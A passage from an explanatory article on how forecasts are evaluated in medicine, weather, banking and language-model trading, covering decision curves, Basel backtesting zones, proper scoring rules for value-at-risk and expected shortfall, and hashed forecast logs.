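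|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | −38 | 0 |
| 25% | −31 | −245 | 0 |

Following the alerts is the best of the three policies only for a hospital that would accept between 8 and 17 needless checks to find one case. A hospital that would accept more should check everyone, and one that would accept fewer should ignore the alerts. A full decision curve would also adjust the model's alert level to match the threshold, which would improve the model's results somewhat. However, the comparison overstates the alerts' value because it counts patients whom doctors had already recognised as ill as cases the alerts found.

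Weather forecasters use a similar measure, relative economic value, which compares the cost of preparing for an event with the loss from being unprepared. It scores climatology 0 and a perfect forecast 1. Alet and colleagues found that, by this measure, FGN's cyclone forecasts improved most on GenCast's where preparing costs little compared with the loss, as it often does before a cyclone.

### What medical guidance now asks for

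In 2025, Ben Van Calster and colleagues published guidance that reviews 32 performance measures for medical prediction models. They recommend reporting the area under the curve, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the forecasts given to patients with and without the disease. They advise against the F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning, because it ignores patients whom a model correctly clears. A developer can also raise a model's F1 score by moving the alert threshold to a level that makes no medical sense.

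Rules for monitoring models after release are less settled. Since December 2024, final FDA guidance has let manufacturers submit an AI device with a plan for future changes and how they will test each one. They can then retrain the model within that plan without a new application. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and how to detect and respond to drift. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

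Collecting the data is harder than it may seem from these rules. The model's supplier may not learn what happened to the patients, and a small hospital may see too few cases. One with 20 cases a year of the predicted disease would need years to notice a moderate loss of calibration, so hospitals that use the same model have good reason to pool their results.

### Probabilities from health chatbots

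Language models are now used to explain medical risks to patients, and some are used to estimate them. In 2023 Adam Rodman and colleagues compared GPT-4's estimates with those of 553 clinicians on five cases. GPT-4's estimates were closer to the reference probabilities in all five cases after a negative test result, but not consistently better after a positive one. Doctors tend to overestimate the chance that a patient is still ill after a negative test, so their estimates were a weak baseline for this important task.

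Putting a probability into words is a separate skill from estimating it correctly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine language models on sets of 100 simulated probabilities, presented for example as a patient's risk of cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of how experts use them. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the risk, though GPT-5.4 by only about 1 point.

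The models also had to describe how uncertain the estimate itself was. A 30% risk might be based on the equivalent of 50 earlier patients or 950, and a patient deciding about chemotherapy might want to know which. The models mostly answered "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.40 at first. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers used the variance of the probabilities as the target. Giving the models the summary figures didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words.

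Neither study compared a chatbot's probabilities with what later happened to real patients. That would require recording the chatbot's answers and following the people who received them.

### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks forecast how much they could lose from trading. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called a breach. If the forecasts are correct, the bank will average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

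The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, sorts banks into zones by their number of breaches. The table assumes that breaches are independent.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Chance if breaches really occur on 1% of days | Chance if they occur on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.02% | 3.0% |

Suppose a bank has seven breaches in a year. A correct model would have at least that many in only 1.4% of years, so the bank is placed in the yellow zone. Under the current standard, its capital multiplier rises from 1.5 to 1.83, which raises its model-based capital requirement by 22%. But a bank whose large losses are twice as frequent as it forecasts still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone in a given year.

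A bank leaves the green zone only if it has too many breaches. In 2008, Christophe Pérignon and colleagues collected figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest banks and found two breaches in 7,354 trading days. Accurate risk estimates would have produced about 74. The banks had greatly overstated their risk but stayed in the green zone.

The number of breaches also doesn't show when they happened. Four spread over a year may be bad luck, while four in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when market conditions change. Statisticians therefore also test whether a breach is more likely the day after another one.

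A forecaster with no knowledge can pass the breach count, just as it can pass a calibration test. A bank that loses money on half of all days could state a value-at-risk of $1 billion on 49 days out of 50 and zero on the fiftieth, and it would average exactly 2.5 breaches a year. The count alone doesn't discourage this, but the capital rules do, because they make a high value-at-risk expensive.

A proper score catches it at once. For a loss L and a stated value-at-risk v, the score is

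0.01v + max(L − v, 0),

and lower is better. Raising v by a dollar costs one cent every day and saves a dollar on each day with a breach, so the best v is the one that losses exceed 1% of the time. An honest $10 million costs $0.1 million a day plus any excess losses. The billion-dollar figure costs $10 million a day.

### Why expected shortfall can't be scored by itself

Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 1%, so unlike value-at-risk it reflects how large the loss will be in a breach. The Basel Committee now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days, but it still backtests value-at-risk. One reason is that no scoring rule makes the true expected shortfall the best forecast to report for every distribution of losses, as Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011.

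An example with the worst 10% of days shows why. Portfolio A loses $4 million every day. Portfolio B loses $8 million on 5% of days and nothing otherwise, so it loses $8 million on half of its worst 10% of days and nothing on the other half. Both have an expected shortfall of $4 million.

If a coin toss decides each day which portfolio the bank holds, the bank loses $8 million on 2.5% of days and $4 million on 50%. The worst 10% of days are all the $8 million days plus enough $4 million days to make up the rest, so the expected shortfall is (2.5 × 8 + 7.5 × 4)/10 = $5 million. But if a scoring rule made $4 million the best report for both A and B, it would also make $4 million the best report for the coin toss, because a report's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for A and B.

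Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that a scorer can score the two measures together. For the worst 1% of days, if v is the correct value-at-risk, the quantity

v + 100 × max(L − v, 0)

has an average equal to the expected shortfall. With a value-at-risk of $10 million and breaches that exceed it by $4 million on average, this comes to $14 million. The factor of 100 also shows how noisy such a test is. One loss of $50 million in a 250-day year would add $16 million to that year's average.

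### Weak signals and short records

The direction of a share price is nearly as hard to predict as a coin toss. If a forecaster is right on 52% of days and states a probability of 52% each time, its expected Brier score is 0.2496, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Showing that it beats guessing takes about 4,900 independent forecasts, or 19 years of daily forecasts for one market. Forecasting a hundred shares a day doesn't shorten this a hundredfold, because most of them rise and fall together.

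Rare large losses make a good record even less informative. A strategy that earns $1 on 99.5% of days and loses $250 on the rest loses about 26 cents a day on average, but it has a 29% chance of getting through a 250-day year without a loss.

Tests of language models as traders have the same problem. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After just over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 was down more than 60%. Each model had only one run and traded volatile assets with borrowed money, so the ranking shows very little about which model forecasts better.

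Longer tests, such as Wang's stock-market backtests, have found little sign of skill. In those backtests, two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. To detect a true difference of 2 points between two models, a tester would need about 83 runs of each, even on the same stretch of market history. More runs wouldn't show whether the better model would also do well in a different year.

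### What each field could borrow

Hospitals could publish forecast records as weather services do. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page lists the error of each official Atlantic forecast since 1970, alongside a simple baseline, so outsiders can recalculate the averages. Although a hospital can't publish patients' records, it can publish how often sepsis followed forecasts of about 5%, 10% or 20% for each version of its model. Showing those figures beside an alert would help doctors judge how seriously to take it.

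They could also borrow the Basel zones, which set in advance what happens after a bad year. If a model gives each of 250 patients a 1% chance of sepsis, the probabilities in the table also apply to them, provided the cases are independent. Up to four sepsis cases would require no action, five to nine would trigger a review, and after ten or more the hospital would switch the model off. Agreeing on these limits before release would avoid a later dispute with the supplier, though patient safety may justify a lower limit.

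Banks and weather services could adopt decision curves and trials from medicine. A bank could use a decision curve to check whether acting on default forecasts would have saved more on bad loans than it lost by turning away good customers. A weather service could run a trial by sending differently worded flood warnings to randomly chosen districts and comparing how many people moved their cars. Its verification scores don't measure how people respond to warnings, and a broadcaster may change a forecast probability before the public sees it, as the Weather Channel did with its chance of rain.

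Every forecaster in these fields could keep a log. Each entry needs the question, the rule for resolving it, the probability, the time, the model version and, later, the outcome. Trading firms and hospitals can't always publish entries in advance, but they can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the entry's text. Nobody can work out the forecast from the hash. When the firm or hospital reveals the entry after the event, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the entry hasn't changed.

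Each entry should include a long random number, because an outsider could otherwise try all hundred or so likely percentages until one matched the published code. The entries should also be numbered consecutively, and the firm must eventually reveal every entry. Otherwise, it could publish codes for both a 90% and a 10% forecast and reveal only the one that turned out well.
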